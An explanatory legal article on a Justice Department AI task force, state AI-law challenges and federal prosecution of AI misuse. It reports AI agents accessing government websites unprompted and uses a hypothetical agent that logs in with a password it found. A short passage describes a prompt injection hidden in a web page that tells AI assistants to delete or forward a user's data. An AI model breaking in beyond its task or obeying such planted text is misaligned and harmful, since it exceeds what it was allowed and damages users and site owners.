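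Delay would be a serious problem if offices have to give notice well in advance. Agents can plan a racketeering case around a review that takes several weeks, but not the case of a bank robber whom police have just caught. The government must bring him before a magistrate judge without unnecessary delay, and a judge must normally find probable cause within 48 hours of an arrest without a warrant. Any advance notice requirement would need an exception for such arrests.

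Over-reporting is more likely than under-reporting, because US attorneys have good reason to show that they are working on the administration's priorities. The same problem arose after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the department's leaders wanted terrorism cases and its offices reported a great many. In 2007 the department's inspector general checked 26 of its terrorism statistics and found only two of them accurate. Prosecutors had labeled some immigration and marriage fraud cases as anti-terrorism even though they had no known link to terrorism. The label "AI-related" is even easier to attach, because AI is now so widely used.

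Advance notice also lets political appointees take an interest in a defendant before a grand jury has voted. The defendant might run a company that donates to the President's party, or might have made a deepfake mocking him. A task force may also want credit for cases. Another Justice Department group, Joint Task Force Vanguard, has already taken credit for several around the country, according to Talking Points Memo's *DOJ Taps Gang, Terrorism Prosecutors to Crack Down on Political Groups*. Vanguard began work in March 2026 in response to a White House directive on domestic terrorism.

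The department could avoid much of this by asking prosecutors for less. A notice a week after the charge would be enough for the task force to count cases. It needs to see the theory of the case before the charge to keep legal arguments consistent, but a prosecutor can describe that theory without naming the defendant.

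## What happened to the department's earlier AI task force?

Blanche folded the AI Litigation Task Force into the new group, Stanciuc reported. During the task force's nine months as a separate unit, the department joined one lawsuit against a state AI law and filed a brief in another, both started by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. The department is not known to have started any such suit itself.

### The December 2025 order and Bondi's memorandum

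President Trump ordered the unit's creation on December 11, 2025, in Executive Order 14365. He wanted a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI and objected to companies having to follow 50 different sets of state rules. The order also set up a process for assessing state laws, and states with "onerous" ones could lose some federal funding, according to Latham & Watkins' *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards* (2025).

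The Commerce Department was supposed to publish a list of onerous laws by March 11, 2026, but still hadn't done so in late April (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). The unit's lawyers therefore spent at least their first few months without the most obvious source of laws to challenge.

Bondi signed the founding memorandum on January 9, a day before the order's 30-day deadline. Copying Trump's wording, she gave the unit the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that conflicted with his policy. The memorandum made the Attorney General or a designee the chair and the Associate Attorney General the vice chair. As Associate Attorney General, Woodward was therefore already second in command of the old unit.

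The other members came from the offices of the Deputy and Associate Attorneys General, the Civil Division, and the office of the Solicitor General, who represents the government in the Supreme Court. Bondi named no one from the Criminal Division, the National Security Division or the FBI, which made sense for a unit that would only bring civil suits. She also told members to consult the White House counsel and the President's advisers on AI and crypto, science, and economic policy about which state laws to challenge.

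### Preemption and interstate commerce

Bondi said the unit could challenge state laws on the grounds that they unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempted them, or that they were "otherwise unlawful".

Preemption means that valid federal law overrides state law. It comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, and Congress sometimes writes it expressly into a statute. Even when Congress hasn't, courts may find that a state rule obstructs a federal one. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), for example, the Supreme Court did not let an injured driver sue Honda under local law for leaving out an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints. Courts may also find that federal regulation is thorough enough to leave the states no room, as the Supreme Court did for the registration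 of immigrants in *Arizona v. United States* (2012).

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law that could override the states' rules. An executive order can't fill that gap, according to a March 2026 analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, which AlgeriaTech summarized. A state rule on AI in medical devices might still well conflict with federal device regulations, but that argument would invalidate only that provision of the state's AI law.

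The commerce argument is also hard to win. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states, and courts have long held that this power limits the states even when Congress has not acted, a rule known as the dormant Commerce Clause. The rule mainly stops states from favoring their own businesses. New Jersey, for example, could not ban other states' garbage from its landfills. Courts can still strike down a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits, but challengers rarely prove this.

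An AI developer would say that it can't reasonably build a separate model for each state, so the strictest state sets the rules for the whole country. Pork producers made a similar complaint about California's ban on selling pork from the offspring of tightly confined sows, because nearly all the farms were in other states. They lost in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). After that decision, the department would need more than evidence that Colorado's rules affect engineers in San Francisco.

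### Colorado

The department's only intervention against a state AI law relied on neither argument. It targeted Colorado's SB24-205, which Trump had singled out in the December order. The legislature passed the law in 2024 to regulate AI systems that make or strongly influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans and education. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", including unintended differences in results between protected groups, and to disclose how they had trained their systems. Companies using the systems had to assess their effects and tell people when a system had played a part in a decision about them.

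xAI sued on April 9, 2026. On April 24 the department moved to intervene, which means joining a case as a party with claims of its own. It had never done this in a challenge to state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

The department's lawyers argued that Colorado had violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. If a bank's model looked only at income and debt but approved 60 percent of white applicants and 45 percent of Black applicants, the bank might be liable for the gap under Colorado's law. The department argued that such liability would push companies to adjust results by race. A defender of the law could reply that the bank need only take reasonable care, perhaps by dropping a factor that adds little accuracy and causes much of the gap. The department also objected to an exemption for systems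 that companies use solely to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, which it saw as permission to discriminate on purpose.

xAI had included a commerce claim, but the department did not. The reason may be procedural. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the Attorney General can intervene in a private equal protection case and seek the same relief as if the government had sued. That gave the department a secure way into the case, whereas a commerce claim would have run straight into the pork decision.

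It's hard to tell how much of this was the task force's work. The heads of the Civil Rights and Civil divisions spoke for the department in its announcement, *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), and of the two, only the Civil Division had a guaranteed seat on the task force. Harmeet Dhillon, who runs the Civil Rights Division, accused Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". Cooper and colleagues noticed that the announcement didn't mention the task force, though they thought the intervention could well have come from Trump's directive.

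The dispute seems to have ended without a ruling on the law. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court decided the company's request for an injunction, and xAI agreed to wait for new state rules before making that request. The legislature then passed a replacement without the mandatory bias audits and disclosures and moved the start date to January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). By mid-July the original law had been repealed, but it was still central to a federal proposal against state AI laws, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. Federal courts don't normally rule on repealed laws, but it is unclear whether the judge has formally closed the case.

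Colorado dropped the provisions the administration disliked most, so the administration can fairly call this a success. But the intervention probably sped up a change that was already under way. Weiser and Governor Jared Polis had both expressed doubts about the law, and legislators had already postponed it.

### Minnesota

Minnesota's HF 1606 took effect on August 1, 2026. It forbids operators of websites, apps and software from letting users create realistic images that add an intimate body part to a photo of an identifiable person. A company can face a penalty of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. According to its complaint, a company can be liable even if it neither knew about the image nor intended it.

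On August 18 the department filed a statement of interest, a brief in which the government gives a court its views without becoming a party. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department's lawyers took no side on whether the judge should block the law. They argued that Minnesota had gone further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. The word "backs" in the title therefore slightly overstates the department's support. The department may have been cautious for political reasons. Trump's December order also called for a bill to override state AI laws but told the officials drafting it to leave child safety laws alone, and Minnesota defended its ban partly as a measure against child sexual abuse material.

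Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on September 4, finding "without hesitation" that the balance of equities favored the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. xAI had waited nearly three months after the signing to ask the court for help, and the judge did not discuss whether its free speech claim was likely to succeed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The company appealed the same day. On October 2, the federal appeals court in St. Louis put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The department had not asked for the hold, so it can't claim much credit for it.

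xAI has also sued over a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. A trial judge refused to block the law, and by April the company's appeal was before the Ninth Circuit. xAI filed that suit in December 2025, before Bondi had set up the unit, and the department does not appear to have joined it.

Two cases in nine months is a thin record for a unit led by the Attorney General. The threat of a lawsuit may have persuaded some legislators to drop bills, which a count of cases would not show, but many others carried on. In June, states were working on rules for chatbots that talk to children, employers' use of AI, and developers' duty to prevent catastrophes, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

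### What the merger changes

The campaign against state laws formally continues, because the new task force took over the earlier task force's current work. The management is also much the same. Woodward, who was vice chair of the earlier task force, now jointly leads the new one, and he supervises both of the divisions that spoke for the department in the Colorado case.

The earlier task force's work has probably become a lower priority. Lawyers who had one task now belong to a group that must also deal with foreign hackers, fraud rings and corporate safeguards, and the department did not list state governments among its targets in November. The effect may be small, because the Civil Division can sue a state without a task force.

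The merger also seems to conflict with the December order, in which Trump asked for a unit with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state laws. An Attorney General can't amend an executive order by memorandum. The lawyers may still work as a separate team inside the new group, or Trump may have approved the change. In any case, outsiders probably couldn't enforce the order in court.

Congress could do far more to limit state AI laws than either task force could. In June the White House was negotiating with members of Congress over a deal to override some of those laws in return for support for child online safety legislation, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026). A Republican and a Democrat in the House also released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's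 *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. Such a law would give the department's lawyers the express preemption they now lack. But on October 26 there was still no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*.

### Can one group oppose AI rules and police AI misuse?

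Bondi's unit existed to free AI companies from rules, while the group that absorbed it wants those companies to keep strong internal controls. Judging from its documents, the department reconciles these aims by combining a single light national policy, which leaves honest companies free to build, with prosecution of people who break the law. Federal fraud statutes are the same in every state, so enforcing them doesn't add to the patchwork of state rules. On this view, the patchwork harms innovation more than one national standard would, and start-ups have the most trouble complying with it, as Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explained.

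The Minnesota case makes this answer somewhat harder to defend. If a man uses an image program to turn a coworker's photo into a nude and posts the result, federal prosecutors can charge him, because Congress made publishing such images a crime in 2025. The department would also like the program's maker to have filters that stop him. Minnesota wants the same filters but makes the company pay when they fail.

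The department reasonably objects that a company risking $500,000 for every image its filter misses might also remove lawful photo editing. Yet without some liability for the company, the coworker bears most of the harm from a weak filter, and prosecutors can bring a case only after the man has posted the picture and someone has identified him.

CBS News noted that opponents in both parties pushed back against Trump's order from the start. A critic can reply that the single national policy doesn't exist yet. If the department defeats a state law, no federal rule automatically replaces it. Colorado's original law, for example, would have required an employer to tell a job applicant that software had helped to reject her. An employer that doesn't disclose this may commit no federal crime, so a task force of prosecutors would have nothing to charge.

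## Which laws can prosecutors use when AI is misused?

Prosecutors mostly have to rely on laws that Congress wrote without AI in mind, and Attorney General Blanche thinks those laws are enough. On September 15, 2026, he told reporters at the White House that "there's a lot of criminal laws" that apply to AI, according to Reuters' *Attorney General Blanche says DOJ would probe AI-related violations* (2026). He said the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke them, but he didn't think its role was to regulate the technology. Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Adalet Bakanlığı, yapay zekayla bağlantılı suçları soruşturacağını açıkladı*, a Turkish report on the same briefing, adds that Blanche said the department had already charged people in many cases involving AI.

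Ten days later OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its models may have targeted government websites (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites*). Its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had obtained data from some US government sites, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026). Blanche still rejected calls for new legislation, arguing on September 27 that existing laws already gave prosecutors the tools to go after bad actors (Bacall, 2026, *AG Blanche rejects calls for new AI laws*). "We don't need it," he said (Charles, 2026, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*).

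Blanche's argument works well for people who deliberately use AI to commit crimes, because few federal crimes depend on which tool was used. It is much weaker for the incidents that prompted the question, in which nobody seems to have told the software to break in.

### Foreign states: stolen secrets, smuggled chips and false workers

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Stealing one is a federal crime if the thief intends to benefit someone other than the owner and either intends to harm the owner or knows the theft will do so. The more serious crime of economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents. Prosecutors don't have to show that the foreign government received anything.

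Linwei Ding's case involved both crimes. Between May 2022 and April 2023, while working at Google, he copied more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. He pasted the material into the notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Meanwhile, he was negotiating to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own.

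Ding's lawyers argued that Google had guarded the documents too loosely for them to count as secrets. A San Francisco jury disagreed and convicted him on January 29, 2026, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. His application to a talent program sponsored by the Shanghai government was unusually helpful to prosecutors on the espionage counts, because in it he wrote that he would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. It is unclear whether the judge has sentenced him yet.

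The law clearly covered Ding's theft of AI technology, which didn't require AI to carry out. It is much harder to prosecute a foreign company for distillation, in which the company opens accounts with an American developer, asks the developer's model millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer sells those answers to every customer, so they are hardly secret, and the trade-secret statute expressly permits reverse engineering. If the company lied about its identity to open the accounts, prosecutors could charge it with wire fraud, but they would have to persuade a court that the lie deprived the developer of property even though the company paid the listed price.

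Export controls cover physical goods as well as software and know-how. The Commerce Department requires a license to send the most powerful AI chips to China, and exporting them without one is a crime if the exporter acts "willfully", which means knowing that the conduct is illegal. Alan Hao Hsu, who ran the company Hao Global from the Houston area, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. He and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, using paperwork that misdescribed the goods and hid their destination. More than $50 million of the money came from China. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and the court set his sentencing for February 2026.

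On December 8, 2025, the day the department announced Hsu's plea, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China in return for a 25 percent cut for the government. This doesn't excuse smugglers, who have no approval. But defense lawyers can cite it when prosecutors tell a judge how dangerous the chips are, and it shows how much this area of criminal law depends on licensing policy that a president can change quickly.

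Sanctions work similarly. Congress lets the President forbid dealings with a hostile country, and anyone who willfully breaks the ban commits a crime. North Korea's remote workers get around the ban by pretending to be Americans. For example, a worker in northeastern China applies for a programming job under a stolen name, and the employer mails a laptop to an address in Texas. A paid helper there plugs it in alongside dozens of others, in what investigators call a laptop farm. The worker controls the laptop from abroad, while the employer sees an ordinary American internet connection.

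The department's October 13 actions against North Korean remote IT worker schemes included charges against 14 people, two arrests, operations at more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas and the seizure of about 187 devices, according to *Justice Department Announces Coordinated Actions to Combat North Korean Remote IT Worker* (2026). The prosecutors and FBI official who commented spoke of stolen identities and laptop farms, and none mentioned AI. In January 2025, however, the FBI had warned that North Korean workers were using AI and face-swapping software in video interviews.

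In an earlier case, Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm from her home in Arizona that helped North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 US companies and brought in over $17 million. She pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy to launder money, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

### Criminal organizations: the $129 million deepfake case

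On November 5, 2026, the day the department announced its task force, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. The three men allegedly used AI to imitate the voices and faces of chief executives and lawyers, tricking companies out of at least $129 million. Kapko (2026) reported in *Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses* that they targeted thousands of victims between July 2024 and February 2026.

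According to the indictment, the scheme usually began with an email from an e-signature service to someone in a company's accounting department who could authorize large transfers. The company's chief executive was supposedly working on a confidential deal and needed the employee to sign a nondisclosure agreement. The agreement gave the employee a reason not to ask colleagues about the deal. The fake executive then sent the employee to an attorney at one of the world's 50 largest law firms, whom the gang also impersonated. A British financial technology company lost almost $11.6 million this way, and a Missouri hospital system lost $4.8 million.

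AI didn't do all the acting. Soall mainly played British lawyers and allegedly read his lines from a handwritten script.

The seven counts rest on three old ideas about crime, and none of the statutes mentions AI. The central idea is wire fraud. To prove it, prosecutors must show that the lies mattered, that they were aimed at money or property, and that a call or message crossed state or national borders. Agreeing to carry out such a scheme is a separate crime, conspiracy, even if the scheme fails.

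Aggravated identity theft adds two years to a sentence when someone knowingly uses a real person's identity during certain other crimes, including wire fraud. The statute lists names and voice prints as means of identification, so a cloned voice might qualify by itself. In *Dubin v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court limited this crime to cases in which the misuse of identity is central to the wrongdoing. Someone who poses as the victim's boss easily meets that test. If a gang instead invents a lawyer, with a made-up name and an AI-generated image, prosecutors can still charge fraud but can't seek the extra two years, because the law covers only real people's identities.

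To prove money laundering, prosecutors must show that a defendant knew the money came from some kind of crime and moved it for a purpose such as hiding its origin. In this case, the money went through accounts in countries including Portugal, Singapore and China, then into cryptocurrency. Hazan allegedly boasted of laundering more than $400 million in three years.

Kapko put the maximum sentence for all seven counts at 104 years. Five carry up to 20 years each, and the two identity theft counts add two years each. A judge is unlikely to impose anything close to that. Authorities arrested Soall and Hazan in Spain and Sheetrit in Britain between June and September, and extradition requests for all three were still pending on November 5, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). Sheetrit's lawyers say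 he had nothing to do with the scheme and that advising clients on cybersecurity doesn't make him a participant.

The indictment contains no hacking charge, because the victims sent the money themselves. When criminals break into a computer, prosecutors use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Its basic offense is obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding the access one has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed what counts as exceeding access. The Court held that a police officer who sold information from a license plate database had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to open the database, though not for that purpose.

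Other parts of the act punish people who damage computers by sending them a program, information, code or command. That wording is broad enough to cover some tricks that didn't exist in 1986. For example, an attacker might hide a sentence in a web page that tells any AI assistant reading it to delete its owner's files. The attacker never logged in to anything, and the sentence is ordinary English, but it's still a command that causes damage. If the sentence only tells the assistant to forward the owner's emails, prosecutors would have a harder time arguing that the attacker "accessed" the owner's computer, and they would probably add a fraud charge if they could.

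### Companies and individuals: false claims about AI

Some AI fraud cases involve hardly any AI. In April 2025 a federal grand jury in New York indicted Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping start-up Nate, for securities and wire fraud. Nate's app was supposed to let users buy things from any online store with a single tap. Saniger raised more than $40 million after telling investors that AI completed the purchases and that people stepped in only when it failed.

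Prosecutors allege that the true automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors, mainly in the Philippines, were typing in customers' orders by hand. They also allege that Saniger restricted access to the company's automation figures and told employees that the rate was a trade secret. The current status of the case is unclear.

Wire fraud applies for the same reason as in the deepfake case. Securities fraud requires a false statement or misleading omission that would matter to a reasonable investor, made with intent to deceive in connection with buying or selling securities such as shares. A founder can safely call an app revolutionary because investors know to discount such words, but an automation rate is a checkable fact. Hiding the rate is also good evidence of intent, because a founder who had honestly misunderstood the technology would have had little reason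 to hide it.

When the government is the victim, the department's civil lawyers can use the False Claims Act. Anyone who knowingly submits a false bill to the federal government owes up to three times the loss, plus a penalty for each bill. Suppose a vendor tells a federal agency that its program catches 95 percent of fraudulent benefit applications, although the vendor's own tests showed 60 percent. The agency buys the program and pays 24 monthly invoices totaling $2 million. If the program was worthless to the agency, the vendor could owe $6 million, plus penalties of roughly $14,000 to $28,000 per invoice, or about $336,000 to $672,000 in total.

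Prosecutors have already applied the act to software that influences doctors. In 2020 Practice Fusion, a medical records company, agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. It had taken money from an opioid maker to show doctors alerts that encouraged them to prescribe more opioids. The alerts followed fixed rules, but a language model sponsored in the same way would raise the same legal problem.

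The False Claims Act also defines "knowingly" differently from the criminal laws. Its definition covers people who know that a bill is false, people who deliberately avoid finding out, and people who recklessly disregard the truth. The hospital with the bad billing software could therefore lose a civil suit over unintended errors if its managers ignored obvious warnings.

### Who is guilty when an AI agent breaks in by itself?

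Nearly all these laws depend on what the defendant knew or wanted.

| Law | What the government must prove about state of mind | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-secret theft | Knowing theft, with intent to benefit someone else and intent or knowledge that the owner will suffer | 10 years |
| Economic espionage | Knowing theft, with intent or knowledge that it will benefit a foreign government or its agents | 15 years |
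| Export-control and sanctions crimes | Willfulness | 20 years |
| Hacking (basic offense) | Intentional access without authorization | 1 year, or 5 if done for profit |
| Wire fraud | Intent to defraud | Usually 20 years |
| Aggravated identity theft | Knowledge that the identity belongs to a real person | 2 years on top of the other sentence |
| Money laundering | Knowledge that the money came from a crime | 20 years |
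| Securities fraud | Willfulness and intent to deceive | 20 years |
| False Claims Act (civil) | Knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard | No prison; triple damages and penalties |

Suppose Dana runs a company that sells investors lists of homes with unpaid property taxes. She tells an AI agent to collect this year's lists from 60 counties. Fifty-nine counties publish theirs, and the last keeps its list behind a staff login. The agent finds a clerk's password in a document the county left online, signs in and copies 90,000 records. Dana had said nothing about passwords. She receives a spreadsheet with the lists from all 60 counties.

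The example resembles real events. In May an OpenAI agent tried to break into a government site after a simple request to retrieve data, according to Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026). The New York Times, which Slashdot quotes, counted at least four other incidents this year, including attempts on university websites.

If Dana had typed in the clerk's password herself, the case would be easy. Prosecutors can't charge the agent, because a program isn't a legal person. They can charge someone who "willfully causes" an act that would be a crime if that person did it directly, so a user who orders an agent to break in is as guilty as any other hacker. But Dana gave no such order, and she also isn't an accomplice in the usual sense, because an accomplice helps someone else commit a crime and under current law the agent can't commit one.

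The case therefore depends on what Dana knew and intended when she started the job. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) points out that the department's own rules require prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized.

If Dana was merely negligent, meaning she missed a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed, she is not guilty, because the crime requires intentional access. Perhaps a careful owner would have limited the agent to public pages, and the county might be able to sue her in state court for the cost of cleaning up. But federal courts are generally reluctant to imprison people for negligence unless Congress has clearly authorized it, as the Supreme Court showed in *Elonis v. United States* (2015) when it overturned a man's conviction for posting threats online.

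Now suppose the agent's maker had warned users that it sometimes tries passwords it finds, and that Dana had read the warning but decided her deadline mattered more. She was reckless, because she consciously took a serious and unjustified risk, and most people would blame her much more for this. But risking a break-in is different from intending one, so the basic hacking offense probably doesn't cover her. The act does punish reckless damage to a computer, but only after an intentional break-in, so prosecutors would face the same problem.

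If Dana had sold the lists to a federal housing agency and certified on each invoice that she had collected them lawfully, recklessness would be enough for a civil suit under the False Claims Act. She could lose three times the contract money without having committed a crime. Peterson and Nolette foresaw this kind of shift. Peterson and Nolette (2025), in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, accepted that AI has no general exemption from the law, but thought prosecutors might turn more to civil statutes while legislatures caught up. ("Scienter" is the lawyers' word for a guilty state of mind.)

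Willful blindness is the prosecutors' best route to a conviction. Suppose Dana's assistant tells her in March that the agent's logs show logins to county systems. Dana says she doesn't want to see them, switches off the logging and runs the same job again in April. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that criminal courts also follow, the Supreme Court held that such a person can be treated as if she had known a fact only if she believes it is very probably true and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Dana took such a step when she switched off the logging, and her assistant's warning gave her reason to believe that the agent was logging in to county systems.

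Even then, Dana's lawyer could argue that willful blindness substitutes only for knowledge, while the hacking statute requires intentional access, and that Dana might have been glad if the agent had found the list on a public page instead. Prosecutors would reply that someone who is almost certain a program will break in and starts it anyway intends the break-in, whatever else she hoped for. The jury would have to decide how sure Dana was in April, after one warning about one agent, and jurors could easily disagree.

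Learning the truth on Friday doesn't make her guilty of Monday's hacking, but what she does next can still be a crime. If she tells a buyer that the county supplied the data, she may commit wire fraud. If she deletes the agent's logs to hinder an investigation, she has obstructed justice. Prosecutors may find these charges easier to prove than the break-in.

The nearest precedent is the case of Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student who in November 1988 released a program that spread from computer to computer, partly by guessing passwords. It copied itself far more often than he had planned and crashed machines across the country. Morris argued that he had never meant to cause damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the government only had to prove that he intended the unauthorized access. Dana would probably avoid conviction because she asked for tax lists,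 whereas Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, takes a tougher view of the companies that develop such agents. He told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it didn't know its agents might behave this way, and that after the second or third, nobody can. The argument has some force, and it could also apply to users who follow the news. But it mostly shows that they knew of a risk. A delivery company with 5,000 vans knows that one of its drivers will probably injure someone this year, and we don't conclude that its managers intend the injury. Kajunju's argument gets stronger as the risk becomes more specific, for example when the same agent has already broken into the same county's server.

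Leonard Bailey, former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he wouldn't look to the current hacking statute for these incidents. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the reports on OpenAI's incidents in July and August would read like a confession if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". Both can be right, because Ohm was describing how serious the acts were and Bailey was asking whom a prosecutor could convict. A company can sometimes be liable for what its staff do, but an individual engineer who neither wanted nor expected the break-in has much the same defense as Dana.

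Prosecutors will often win or lose these cases on the evidence before the legal theory matters. The December guidance tells them to ask whether a company's records reliably show what its AI system did and the human instructions, decisions and warnings around its use (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*). In Dana's case, the instruction she typed on Monday could clear her, and the assistant's message in March could help convict her. If the agent's provider stores neither prompts nor outputs, prosecutors may have only a spreadsheet and two people's memories as evidence.

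### Should Congress write new laws?

Supporters of new legislation can cite one recent success, the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law against publishing fake nudes. Before Congress passed it, no federal criminal law squarely covered such images of adults. Blanche could reply that the act was a narrow fix for an identifiable gap, but many people asking for a law on AI agents want the same kind of fix.

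The most direct proposal would be to make it a crime to recklessly release an AI agent that then breaks into a computer. Bailey doubted that amending the hacking statute would help, since such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. The drafters could partly answer this objection by referring to "a program" instead of AI, so that the law would also cover an old-fashioned computer worm.

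A harder objection is that honest users can't judge the risk. If a bookkeeper could face prison because an agent did something its developer hadn't predicted, many bookkeepers would sensibly stop using agents. A recklessness standard protects people who didn't know of the danger, though it might also protect those who never read the warnings.

Congress could go further and drop the mental element altogether for the people in charge, as it has for food and drugs. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. He had delegated the cleaning to others, but he was still liable because he had the authority to prevent the problem and hadn't done so. A similar law for AI would give executives a strong reason to check their agents, but it would be hard to defend if the penalty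 were a long prison term.

O'Keefe et al. (2025), writing in the Fordham Law Review, instead propose placing legal duties directly on AI agents and building agents that follow existing laws. Today's leading systems can already read and reason about legal texts, and the law has extended duties to nonhumans before, when it began to treat corporations as persons. Under this proposal, the agent in Denver would itself have had a duty to stay out of the county's server, regardless of what Dana knew.

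One could instead ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* objects that this shortcut, which it calls the "Fictive Approach", can't handle laws written only for AI and makes it awkward to develop new rules on what counts as an AI agent's state of mind. But actual duties would be weak as criminal law, since nobody can imprison a program. Dana's lawyer might also blame the agent, which has no assets. The duties would mainly help during development, by giving developers a standard to build and test against.

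Other proposals focus on punishment, such as the National Consumers League's (2025) call for stronger penalties for financial crimes committed with AI. The League also wants AI companies held accountable for failing to make their systems resist fraud. In the deepfake case, three men already face up to 104 years each, but the government hasn't yet brought them to the United States, which suggests that maximum sentences aren't the main problem. Funding investigators would probably deter more fraud than adding ten years to a maximum sentence that judges rarely come close to imposing.

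NetChoice (2023), a trade group for internet companies, makes Blanche's case in more detail. It lists harms such as biased lending, misleading marketing and stolen intellectual property, and names an existing law or agency for each. The list is persuasive for the harms it covers, but it concerns "bad actors" misusing AI and dates from 2023, when problems with chatbots were more familiar than problems with agents, such as an agent finding a password.

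Blanche's position has become politically harder to maintain. Smalley reported in December that the administration faces a backlash from the public and some Republican lawmakers over its hands-off approach to AI. State officials are also pressing Congress. One example is *Attorney General Mayes Urges Congress to Protect Americans from Unchecked AI Development*, from the Arizona Attorney General's Office.

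Blanche is right about Soall, Saniger and Hsu, if prosecutors can prove what they allege in the first two cases. In a case like Dana's, usually nobody is guilty under existing criminal law. Whether that's a gap in the law or the correct result depends on how often such break-ins happen and how much harm they do. If agents become common and keep finding passwords, a recklessness offense seems the most reasonable addition, because it would cover people who ignored a known danger but not those who were merely unlucky.

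### Has the task force brought any of these cases?

The Justice Department is not known to have credited any prosecution to the task force. Stanciuc expected the task force to lead AI prosecutions, but the department named no case in its December 3 announcement. Blanche did promise in the announcement that the department would "continue investigating and prosecuting SI misconduct".

The cases against Ding, Hsu, Chapman and Saniger all began before the October memorandum, and the North Korean actions became public on the day Blanche signed it. The Manhattan US attorney's office and the FBI's New York office announced the deepfake indictment, and the third defendant had already been in custody in Britain for five weeks when the task force was created. Readers are most likely to connect this case with the task force, because both were announced on November 5 and prosecutors used the term "super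 intelligence" in both announcements.

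## What do prosecutors now expect of companies that build or use AI?

The task force helped produce guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies, though it has no known prosecutions of its own. In the December guidance, Attorney General Blanche told prosecutors to look beyond a company's records and ask what it allowed its AI to do and who was responsible for overseeing it. Once a company is under investigation, its answers can affect whether the department charges it, how much it pays and whether an outsider supervises it afterwards, but the guidance doesn't create a legal duty to have good answers.

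### Why a company's controls matter

Under federal law, a company is generally guilty of a crime if an employee commits it while doing their job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court accepted this principle in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), upholding the conviction of a railroad whose traffic managers had given a sugar refiner illegal rebates. A company can be convicted even if it forbade the conduct. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld Hilton Hotels' conviction over an illegal boycott of suppliers, although managers at its Portland hotel had twice told the purchasing agent not to take part.

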